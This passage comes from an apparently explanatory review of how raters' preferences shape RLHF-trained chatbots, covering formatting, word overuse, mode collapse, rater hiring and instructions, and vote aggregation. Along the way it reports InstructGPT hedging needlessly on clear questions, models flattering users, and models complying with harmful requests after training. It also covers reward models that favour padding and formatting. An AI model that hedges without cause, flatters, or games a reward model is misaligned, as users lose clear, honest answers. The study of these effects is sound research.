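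Factual errors also affected overall quality scores much less than refusals did. Assertiveness and quality were correlated at 0.68, but this alone doesn't show that raters reward assertiveness, since good answers may sound more assured.

The evidence that training makes models more assertive is weaker. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command at the same level of quality. Cohere fine-tuned Command on preference scores without reinforcement learning. But the two models also differed in size and training data, and Hosking and colleagues call the result preliminary.

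### Formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes in *From Lists to Emojis*. Lists appeared in 38.8% of chosen answers and 31.7% of rejected ones, bold text in 7.6% and 4.5%, and exclamation marks in 18.5% and 15.8%. Chosen answers were also longer, averaging 192 words against 160. Longer answers have more room for lists, so these counts can't show how much the formatting itself influenced the votes.

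One experiment isolated the effect of formatting on reward models. The researchers removed every answer containing bold text or lists from a dataset. They then added a few pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, and labelled the formatted answer as chosen. They tested each reward model on 200 new pairs of this kind.

| Share of added pairs | Reward model prefers the list | Reward model prefers bold text |
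|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

This small number of examples was probably enough because nothing else in the data indicated whether lists or bold text were good. The added labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike those of real raters, and GPT-4 rather than people had labelled the rest of the data. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can easily learn to favour formatting, but not how strongly it would do so if trained on real votes. Each Arena vote is weaker evidence that formatting is good, but a far larger share of the votes provide such evidence.

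Zhang and colleagues found that versions of Llama 3 trained with these reward models used more bold text and more lists. The increase was larger when training kept generating new answers and scoring them than when it used one fixed batch. Even the reward model trained without any formatted answers led the language model to use more formatting, so raters' tastes can't be the whole explanation.

### Overused words

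Chatbots are notorious for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate". For *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. One version was the base model, and the other had been trained by Meta on preference labels. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the trained version's. For "underscore" the figures were 4.3 and 124.9. The trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those were also more frequent in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

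The trained version had also been through instruction tuning and safety training. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most likely cause, but the comparison can't separate its effect from theirs.

They therefore tested whether people like these words. They made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, and in each pair one abstract contained many more of the overused words. They left out "delve" and 20 other notorious examples because readers might have reacted against them. They recruited 400 participants from the Global South, where technology companies often hire raters, and 90% of them lived in Africa. After they excluded people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, 4,039 choices remained. Participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

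This evidence is weak. The main significance test treats every choice as independent, although there were only 30 pairs and each participant judged up to 20 of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between pairs and participants, but they tested its estimate against zero, when the relevant comparison is 50%. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, which could easily happen by chance.

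The word "nuanced" is a further problem for the theory. Its use had grown more than any other word's, yet the wordier abstract won only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, and they suggest the word may have stuck out and annoyed people.

If raters do prefer such words, it is still unclear why. The reason may be their background or the task. Raters tend to be young and to live in the Global South, while most complaints about "delve" have come from the Global North. Some commentators have suggested that the words are more common in the raters' own varieties of English, but earlier work by Juzek and Ward did not support this. Alternatively, people from any region may treat certain words as a sign of quality when they skim unfamiliar text. The study had no participants from the Global North and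 only one kind of task, so it can't show which explanation is right.

### Familiar text

Chatbots also repeat themselves from one conversation to the next. A user who asks five times for a joke about coffee may get the same one each time, about a coffee that filed a police report because it got mugged. Researchers call this loss of variety "mode collapse" and usually blame the training algorithm. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) also blame the raters in *Verbalized Sampling*. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Raters might therefore have a typicality bias, a preference for familiar text over equally good but less usual text.

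The base model provides a convenient measure of familiarity, because it has learned which text is common. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p_base(y | x)

where r_true is how good the answer really is and α is the strength of the typicality bias. Putting this into the formula for the ideal trained model gives

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x) × exp(β × r_true(x, y)) × exp(αβ log p_base(y | x))

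The sign ∝ means that the two sides are equal once the probabilities have been scaled to add up to 1. The last factor is just p_base(y | x) raised to the power αβ, so

p_new(y | x) ∝ p_base(y | x)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × r_true(x, y))

Among equally good answers, only the first factor matters. Suppose the base model tells three equally good jokes 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If αβ is 2, training cubes these probabilities and rescales them to about 89%, 11% and 0.4%. As αβ grows, the model ends up telling only the first joke.

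To test whether α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which human raters scored each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful, close to a 60–40 split.

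In four more datasets, the chosen answer was the more typical one 52 to 62% of the time, depending on the dataset and the base model. But GPT-4 supplied all the labels in one of them, and another mixed several sources.

The HelpSteer result shows that raters preferred typical text, but this preference may not be a bias. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, relevance or completeness, and clear writing is often predictable. The test didn't control for these qualities or for length.

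The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average per token, so for a joke of 20 tokens the measured effect has to be divided by 20. With α at 0.57 and β at 5, the exponent is then about 1.14 instead of 3.85, and the favourite joke's share rises from 60% to only 63%. Much stronger optimisation could still raise it a lot, to about 83% at β = 50. The data therefore support the direction of the effect, but they don't show that typicality bias is a large cause of mode collapse.

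Zhang and colleagues also found that models recover some of the lost variety when the user asks for several responses with their probabilities, for example five jokes. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one piece at a time. Trained models evidently keep much of their variety, but the method would work equally well if the algorithm had caused the collapse.

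### Cues that nobody guessed

All these studies tested for cues that researchers already suspected of swaying raters, so they could not reveal a preference no one had thought to test for, such as a liking for jokes. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the cues first and names them afterwards.

The researchers convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one answer's numbers from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe these differences using 32 features, of which only about four apply to each pair. A language model reads a few pairs where a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". A second language model applies that description to new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results match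 the feature's values well enough. Finally, they estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in word count fixed.

The features capture about two-thirds of a full reward model's advantage over guessing. The researchers also compared them with explanations that some raters had written for their choices. The explanation matched at least one of the pair's four active features 60% of the time, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

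Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The datasets were Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF, Community Alignment, PRISM (in which people discussed contentious subjects with chatbots), a collection based on Reddit votes, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture. The table gives some results for the first five.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
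|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic, leaves out criticism | +12 |
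| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit | Definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

Two preferences held across the datasets, one for direct answers that stay on topic and one for structured formatting over plain paragraphs. The effect of formatting in Arena remains after controlling for length, whereas the raw counts in *From Lists to Emojis* could not separate formatting from length. The dislike of uncertainty in HH-RLHF fits the findings on confidence, and Movva and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on that dataset made models overconfident.

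Many other preferences differed between datasets. Raters on Reddit and Arena favored answers with flippant jokes, while those in HH-RLHF disfavored them. Reddit users liked answers that stressed harms and negative consequences, but Community Alignment's raters disliked them. Developers often mix such datasets, and the contradictory preferences may then cancel out or affect the model in unintended ways.

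A dataset can show that raters prefer a quality only if its answers differ in that quality. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed people to start conversations about values. But PRISM used 21 models, whose answers differed mostly in style and in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, so its answers differed more in content.

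The features are correlated with raters' preferences, and some are easy to misread. Community Alignment's raters seem to dislike environmental advice, but this is more likely because the answers brought up sustainability when it was irrelevant to the question than because of the raters' politics. 75% of them described themselves as in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic even when users ask about it.

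### Legitimate tastes

Many of these preferences could be reasonable. A longer answer often contains more information, and a list is easier to scan than a paragraph. Correcting a reward model for these preferences may therefore do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which two ways of removing length bias made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

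*One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore sets a more limited goal for its tests on maths questions than a reward that ignores length altogether. The aim is for length to make no difference when two answers are equally correct, so that padding can't make a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

This defence doesn't work for confidence, because Hosking and colleagues asked people to find factual errors, which are not a matter of taste. If an assertive tone makes people miss errors they are looking for, it biases their judgement.

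For length and formatting, the defence justifies the raters' choices but not necessarily the trained model's behaviour. Preferring lists 60% of the time is not the same as wanting them 98% of the time. Raters' preference for length also has limits. In Hosking and colleagues' data, quality scores rose with length only until the answers became repetitive. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test set entirely from Arena votes in which people chose the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting.

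Raters' tastes also vary. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowers an answer's win rate by 48 points on average, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters prefer paragraphs. A single model trained on everyone's choices would serve that minority badly. Learning each rater's preference between the two formats from up to 16 conversations improved predictions slightly.

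Arena voters' dislike of refusals is probably also a real taste that many of them would admit to. But they often rejected an answer that rightly refused a toxic request and chose one that went along with it. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of the clearest cases and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a standard set of safety tests rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, with no measurable loss on maths or instruction following.

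In doing so, they replaced what the voters wanted with a different target. Applying the same reversal to the leaderboard moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 112, enough to overtake Gemini 1.5 Pro.

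## The case that bias enters through who is hired and what they are told

Movva and colleagues changed the reward model's target after people had voted, by reversing the labels on toxic requests. Developers usually set the target beforehand, when they choose whom to hire as raters and what to tell them. A third explanation attributes models' slant to these choices. The bias it describes is mostly explicit, since an employer could publish its hiring test and instructions.

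### How OpenAI chose its raters

The most detailed public account of a rater pool is still the 2022 account of InstructGPT's raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, found no further information about the raters for GPT-4 and later work.

Ouyang and colleagues assessed candidates in four ways. They measured how often each candidate agreed with them on which texts in a small collection were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and on how to rank answers. They also graded each candidate's replies to delicate prompts out of seven, and asked for which topics and cultural groups the candidate felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement on the first two measures and a grade of six on the third, but made the final choice subjectively.

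The 75% mark was demanding. In an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, the researchers had agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose, but candidates apparently had to match the researchers about as well as the researchers matched each other. Such a test favours people who share the researchers' outlook as well as people with good judgement. The sensitive texts included political ones, so a careful candidate with different ideas about what is offensive could have failed.

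Nineteen of the roughly 40 raters answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 89% had a university degree. For the earlier summarisation project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 21 raters, who were more likely to be White and American than this group.

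Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model reflects their raters' preferences and also their own: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Customers also had an influence, because most of the prompts came from them, and the first people on OpenAI's customer waiting list were its own employees.

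The screening may have mattered less than one would expect. OpenAI hired other raters from the same suppliers without testing them, and kept their labels out of the training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. They also agreed with one another slightly more often, 77.3% of the time compared with 72.6% for the screened raters.

The two groups of raters did not differ, but this was an easy test. The largest InstructGPT model beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, a gap that most people would notice whatever their outlook. A difference between the groups would have been more likely to appear with contested prompts or with raters recruited in some other way.

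### What instructions can change

OpenAI told its raters to reward "epistemic humility", or admitting what one doesn't know. InstructGPT then hedged even when the answer was fairly clear. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and discussed the cannonball's weight and what the pumpkin was made of. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because the instruction led raters to favour hedging and the reward model learned that preference.

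OpenAI did not train a second model without the instruction, so this remains a suspicion. It is plausible because raters without such an instruction seem to have the opposite preference. Anthropic mostly let the crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and they tended to reject answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected. If OpenAI is right, a written instruction reversed raters' usual preference and introduced a different fault.

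As a second example, OpenAI gave raters different priorities in training and in the final evaluation. In training, helpfulness came first, partly because the opposite order would have required OpenAI to decide which requests the model should refuse. In the final evaluation, raters could prefer a more helpful answer to a more truthful or harmless one only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. The model, trained under the first set of priorities, mostly did what users asked, even when the request was harmful. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

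Some of the instructions touched on politics. As an example of truthfulness, OpenAI told raters that if a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise instead of calling the matter unclear. The instruction asks only for accuracy and would be just as sound with a politician from the other party, though a critic might read the choice of example as a sign of sympathy for one side. Raters also recorded whether an answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgement, which shows that OpenAI was interested in the question but not that it penalised opinions.

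More recent instructions have become public through leaks. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users. According to internal documents, the contractors were training the chatbot to be less sycophantic and to stop presenting itself as human. OpenAI was using an explicit instruction to counter the preference for agreement that many researchers blame for sycophancy.

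This works only if raters can recognise flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received flattering advice often called it objective, and raters can't follow an instruction to mark down flattery if they don't notice it. The contractors have one advantage in that they are reading other people's conversations and aren't being flattered themselves.

Instructions may also be too vague to set a target. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a rater told to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, the standards of some community or a personal view. But all the InstructGPT raters who were surveyed agreed that the instructions made their task clear. Even so, people can each be sure of what an instruction means and still understand it differently, which might account for some of their disagreement.

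### When someone else does the judging

An employer may choose raters carefully and instruct them well and still not get their judgement, because the raters may use AI to do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. They said the rules forbid them to use AI for the work, and two said people had lost their jobs for it. One admitted using AI and shared an apparent termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the three worked for Mercor, a company that supplies such contractors. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

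A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, described choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. All four spoke anonymously, and their accounts don't show how common these practices are, though one said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands.

Random clicking and sabotage would do limited damage. Suppose careful raters choose the better of two answers 80% of the time, so the reward model scores it 1.39 higher than the other. If one rater in ten clicks at random, the better answer wins 77% of the time and the gap falls to 1.21. If that rater instead tries to pick the worse answer, and is as good at spotting it as the others, the better answer wins 74% of the time and the gap falls to 1.05. In both cases, the reward model still ranks the two answers correctly.

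AI use is different because raters who consult the same chatbot bring the same biases into their ratings. Say that a chatbot picks the longer of two equally good answers 90% of the time, and that one rater in ten copies its verdict while the rest pick each answer equally often. The longer answer then wins 54% of the time. After training at β = 5, a base model that had written longer and shorter answers equally often would write the longer one 69% of the time. A survey of the raters' age or nationality would not reveal this bias.

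A copied choice between two answers would also be hard to catch. According to the documents and contractors, reviewers look for repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Those signs can reveal that a written critique was copied, but a choice has no words or punctuation to check.

### Do different groups want different answers?

If the choice of raters matters, models trained on their feedback should move towards the raters' opinions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared the survey answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of Americans. Four were base models trained only on internet text, and five had been trained further to suit people better. The base models' answers were closest to those of lower-income and moderate Americans, while the answers of OpenAI's newer trained models were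 closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans. The researchers noted that this second group resembled the raters described in the InstructGPT paper.

The resemblance is only partial. InstructGPT's raters were well educated, but few of those surveyed were American, and OpenAI did not report their politics. The further training also included supervised learning on written examples and whatever instructions the companies had given. The comparison therefore shows that opinions shifted somewhere between the base model and the product, but not that the raters' own opinions caused the shift.

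Testing that link requires data on who made each choice. Such data are rare, partly because they are expensive to collect. PRISM, one of the main attempts, links the ratings of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their backgrounds and stated preferences, although their scores are not always consistent with each other.

For evaluation, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, called HUMAINE. The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models from 2025. Each participant chose a topic, sent at least three messages to two unnamed models at once, and then picked a winner overall and on four narrower qualities. The researchers fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that adjusted for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics.

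Age made the largest difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. Between the same age groups in the UK, it fell from second to tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people and came first overall. Older participants called a tie 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

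These shifts look larger than they are. Many models in the lower part of the table had nearly the same score, so a small change in votes could move one of them several places, and some movement would occur by chance. All three authors work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants and sells access to such samples. Still, it is interesting that Democrats and Republicans ranked the models fairly similarly in conversations on topics they chose, which were mostly requests for information. They might well disagree more about answers on abortion or immigration, and a ranking based on all topics would hide that disagreement.

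The participants were least decisive about trust, ethics and safety, where 65% of comparisons ended in a tie. Ordinary conversations seldom give people much reason to judge these qualities. A developer who wants raters' views on them would have to choose prompts that raise these issues, which gives the developer another way to influence the result.

### One score for a divided pool

A reward model gives each answer a single score even when raters want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what this score represents. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income or the task instructions. HH-RLHF, for instance, combines labels from raters looking for the more helpful answer with labels from raters looking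 for the less harmful one, and a reward model trained on both sets cannot distinguish them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model then ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. To find an answer's Borda count, take the share of judges who prefer it to each alternative and average these shares. With the same number of alternatives for every answer, adding them up gives the same ranking:

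total for answer a = sum of P(a preferred to b) over every other answer b

The proof assumes unlimited labels, a reward model that can assign any scores, and equally frequent comparisons of every pair. When the Bradley-Terry formula fits the labels as well as it can, each answer's predicted shares add up to the same total as its actual shares. An answer with a higher reward always has a higher predicted total, so the rewards must rank the answers in the same order as the actual totals.

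Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Each cell in the table below gives the share of raters who prefer the row's answer to the column's.

| Answer | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 |

B gets the highest reward, although most raters put A first. The best-fitting reward for B is about 0.53 higher than the reward for A, so the reward model predicts that 37% of raters would choose A over B, when 55% would. If the base model writes all three answers equally often, training at β = 5 produces a model that writes B about 93% of the time.

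B is arguably a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks it last, while 45% of raters rank A last. The effect of C is harder to defend. If raters had seen only A and B, A would have won 55 to 45 and received the higher reward. Adding C, which is nobody's first choice, makes B the winner. The developer decides which answers raters see, and can therefore change the result without changing the raters or their instructions.

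Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters could also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example, B's total falls if A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B. Once more than 35% of all raters (nearly two-thirds of A's supporters) do this, A has the highest total. This would take a lot of coordination, so it is a more realistic worry with a public voting site or an organised campaign than with contractors who work separately.

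Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users feel this way and lose one unit of benefit from reading about it, while the other 20% gain ten units, including the information would benefit users by 1.2 units on average. But answers that include it would lose 80% of comparisons, and a model that started out including it half the time would, after training at β = 5, include it in about one in a thousand answers. The harm comes from who was asked and how the formula combines their answers, even though no rater is prejudiced or mistaken.

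Models seem to give much less varied advice than people would. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues wrote 2,262 everyday dilemmas with two possible courses of action, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. Ten people judged each dilemma, and 25 models, told to choose one option, answered it repeatedly. Even where the people split evenly, a typical model gave the same advice more than 91% of the time. Ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time.

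Pooling raters' choices can't produce this effect by itself if the raters are evenly split. When they choose each option half the time, neither earns a higher reward, and training leaves the base model's proportions unchanged. Either the companies' raters leaned further to one side than these ten people did, or the models converged for some other reason, such as similar training text. Taubenfeld and colleagues did not compare the models before and after feedback training, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

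### What raters are for

Whether a lopsided pool of raters is biased depends on the role the developer wants them to play. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In the first, extension, raters apply the developer's own judgement to more cases than the developer has time for. In the second, they provide evidence about facts or about what some community thinks. In the third, they have the authority to decide how the model should behave because they represent the public, as a jury or a small legislature would.

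| Role | Whom to hire | What would count as bias |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Departing from the developer's judgement |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Getting the facts wrong in a consistent direction |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Misreporting what the community thinks |
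| Authority | A random, representative group | Leaving people out, or overruling the group |

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, since its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. By that standard, it made sense to hire people who agreed with the researchers, and it hardly matters that nobody surveyed was over 65. Coyne calls complaints about representativeness "misplaced" in such a case. That seems right as a judgement of the raters, but it doesn't address the objection that a company's preferences shouldn't govern a product used by hundreds of millions of people. That objection is to the role the raters were given, and screening them better would only make the model reflect the company's preferences more closely.

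What disagreement among raters means also depends on their role. If they are extending the developer's judgement or reporting facts, disagreement is mostly error, and the developer can reasonably check their labels against an answer key or take a majority vote. If they represent a divided public, disagreement is part of what the developer wanted to learn, so removing raters who disagree with the company would defeat the purpose. A company that did this while presenting its raters as the voice of the public would also seem to share responsibility for the model's behaviour with people who never controlled it.

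Coyne recommends using different raters and instructions for different qualities. Developers may decide the chatbot's tone for themselves, but knowledgeable raters should check medication doses, and a community's members should say what it finds offensive. For political controversies, Coyne prefers to give raters the authority to decide. For example, who won the 2020 US election is a factual question, but Coyne thinks that whether a chatbot should take a stance on it or refuse to answer needs democratic input.

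This last recommendation is the most debatable. A representative group might vote for the chatbot to withhold a true answer because many members dislike that answer, and users who wanted the truth would be worse off. Coyne accepts that raters' authority should have limits, but someone has to set them. The developer must also decide how much weight to give each of the separate qualities when they conflict. Coyne says this decision, too, could follow any of the three roles.

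In the example with answers A, B and C, a developer that treats raters as an extension of itself could overrule them and pick whichever answer it prefers. A developer that wants evidence of public opinion should record the 55–45 split. If the raters have authority, the choice between majority rule, which favours A, and the Borda count, which favours B, is a question of fairness. Standard reward-model training follows the Borda count, whether or not the developer has considered the alternatives.

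## The case that many ratings express no settled preference

Majority rule and the Borda count both assume that raters have preferences to combine. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, doubt that raters always do. RLHF rests on three assumptions: each rater prefers one of the answers, the task captures this preference, and pooling many labels recovers what people want. Researchers who study disagreement among raters have mostly questioned the third. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the other two come first, because no voting rule can recover a preference that raters never had.

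People who make this case accept that most raters probably have a stable preference when one answer is clearly better. They worry more about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where developers rely on human raters because no answer key exists.

### Answers without opinions

The oldest evidence comes from political surveys. Interviewers asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) found that on some issues the answers looked almost random from one interview to the next. He inferred that many people had no opinion and made one up to oblige the interviewer. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes.

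Converse tested this idea with a simple model in which some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. In this model, anyone who switches sides between the first two interviews is answering at random, so their third answer should be unrelated to their second. The results matched the model almost exactly on a question about electric power and housing, and came close on the others.

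People may also react to the options in front of them without having a settled preference. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argues that people often construct a preference while answering. One sign is the preference reversal, in which someone chooses option A over option B but gives B the higher score. In the line of research that Tversky and Kahneman began, people also choose differently when the same outcome is worded as a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% mortality rate.

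Ratings of chatbot answers show something like a reversal. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored answers one at a time and also in pairs, and the two methods gave inconsistent results in 58% of 500 comparisons, perhaps because annotators attend to different qualities when they see two answers together. A constructed preference still gives some information, since it reflects things the rater cares about, but it may not hold with another wording or on another day.

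Raters can also have firm preferences about different things. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical enough to act on. Each might repeat their own scores exactly if asked again, so asking twice would not expose the difference in interpretation. A developer who mistook their disagreement for a clash of values might train a personalised model for each of them, when clearer instructions would have been enough.

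### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM and in *PluriHarms*, a newer dataset of harm judgements. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people score the same 150 prompts, many of them chosen because they were borderline, from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 19.9% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, compared with 35.7% of 673 pairs in *PluriHarms*.

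Both figures include differences that a careful rater might intend. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical answers as well as identical prompts. In the others, the rater may have liked one answer better. A wider search of nearly 44,000 PRISM pairs gave a rate of 54.9%, but it seems to have matched pairs by their prompts, so the same objection applies.

The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts. One researcher compared the prompts in each pair, and judged that one was more harmful than the other in four pairs and that the two made equivalent requests in the other three. In those three pairs, 29% of raters' scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

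The clearest contradictions are 44 cases from PRISM in which one person, on separate occasions, gave very different scores to the same answer from the same model. The researchers sorted these cases by what they thought had gone wrong.

| Diagnosis | Example | Scores from one person | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
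| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
| Mistake in doing the task | A reply that only repeated the user's question | 47, 1 | 4 |
| Real but unsettled view | Agreement with a user's remark about insurrection | 63, 85 | 1 |

The diagnoses are the researchers' interpretations. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference anyone might have about such exchanges. They also examined only cases with large gaps, so the table can't show how common non-attitudes are.

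Scores may also make raters' preferences look less settled than they are. A rater could give the same greeting 50 one day because it is unremarkable and 100 the next because nothing is wrong with it. When people assessed the sections of 50 research papers twice for *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), their rankings were more stable than their exact scores. Preference labels, which rank responses, may therefore be steadier than the scores in PRISM.

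### Asking for the same choice twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small experiment in which ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They chose the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called that answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Developers who discard the strength of a preference before training may therefore be losing information about which labels are reliable. Writing about political surveys, Kinder (2006) similarly urged researchers in *Belief systems today* to pay at least as much attention to attitudes held with conviction as to non-attitudes.

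The 68% has two very different possible explanations, leaving ties aside. Raters might have a firm view on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. They would then repeat all of their choices on the first group and half on the second, which gives 36% + 32% = 68%. Or they might lean towards one answer in every pair and pick it 80% of the time, in which case they would repeat a choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², also 68%.

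Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude the coin tosses from training, but they accept that such a leaning is a weak preference and that training on it can be reasonable. A third session, like Converse's third interview, would not distinguish coin tosses from leanings. Someone with a steady 80–20 leaning who switches sides has picked each answer once, so their third choice is equally likely to match the first or the second. Converse's result therefore doesn't prove that the people who switched had no opinion.

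### Inconsistency with a direction

Ratings chosen purely at random would only add noise, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' inconsistency also biases judgements in one direction.

Their most striking example is a pair of prompts asking how to run a nuclear reactor dangerously while bypassing its safety systems. One rater scored the first wording 100 and the second 0. The average across raters was also higher for the first, at 79.6 against 64.7, so adding more raters would not remove the difference. The second wording mentioned maximising power output, which may have sounded more like ordinary engineering. In another pair, about reverse-engineering software, 22% of raters gave the two wordings scores more than 30 points apart, but these differences cancelled out and the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3.

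The wording of raters' instructions can also affect how much they agree. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an earlier study in which paraphrasing the guidelines reduced agreement between raters from 0.81 to 0.72, where 1 is complete agreement, even though the raters confirmed that the task was the same.

To look for a more general direction, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and child harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

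inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of equally many of that rater's scores picked at random

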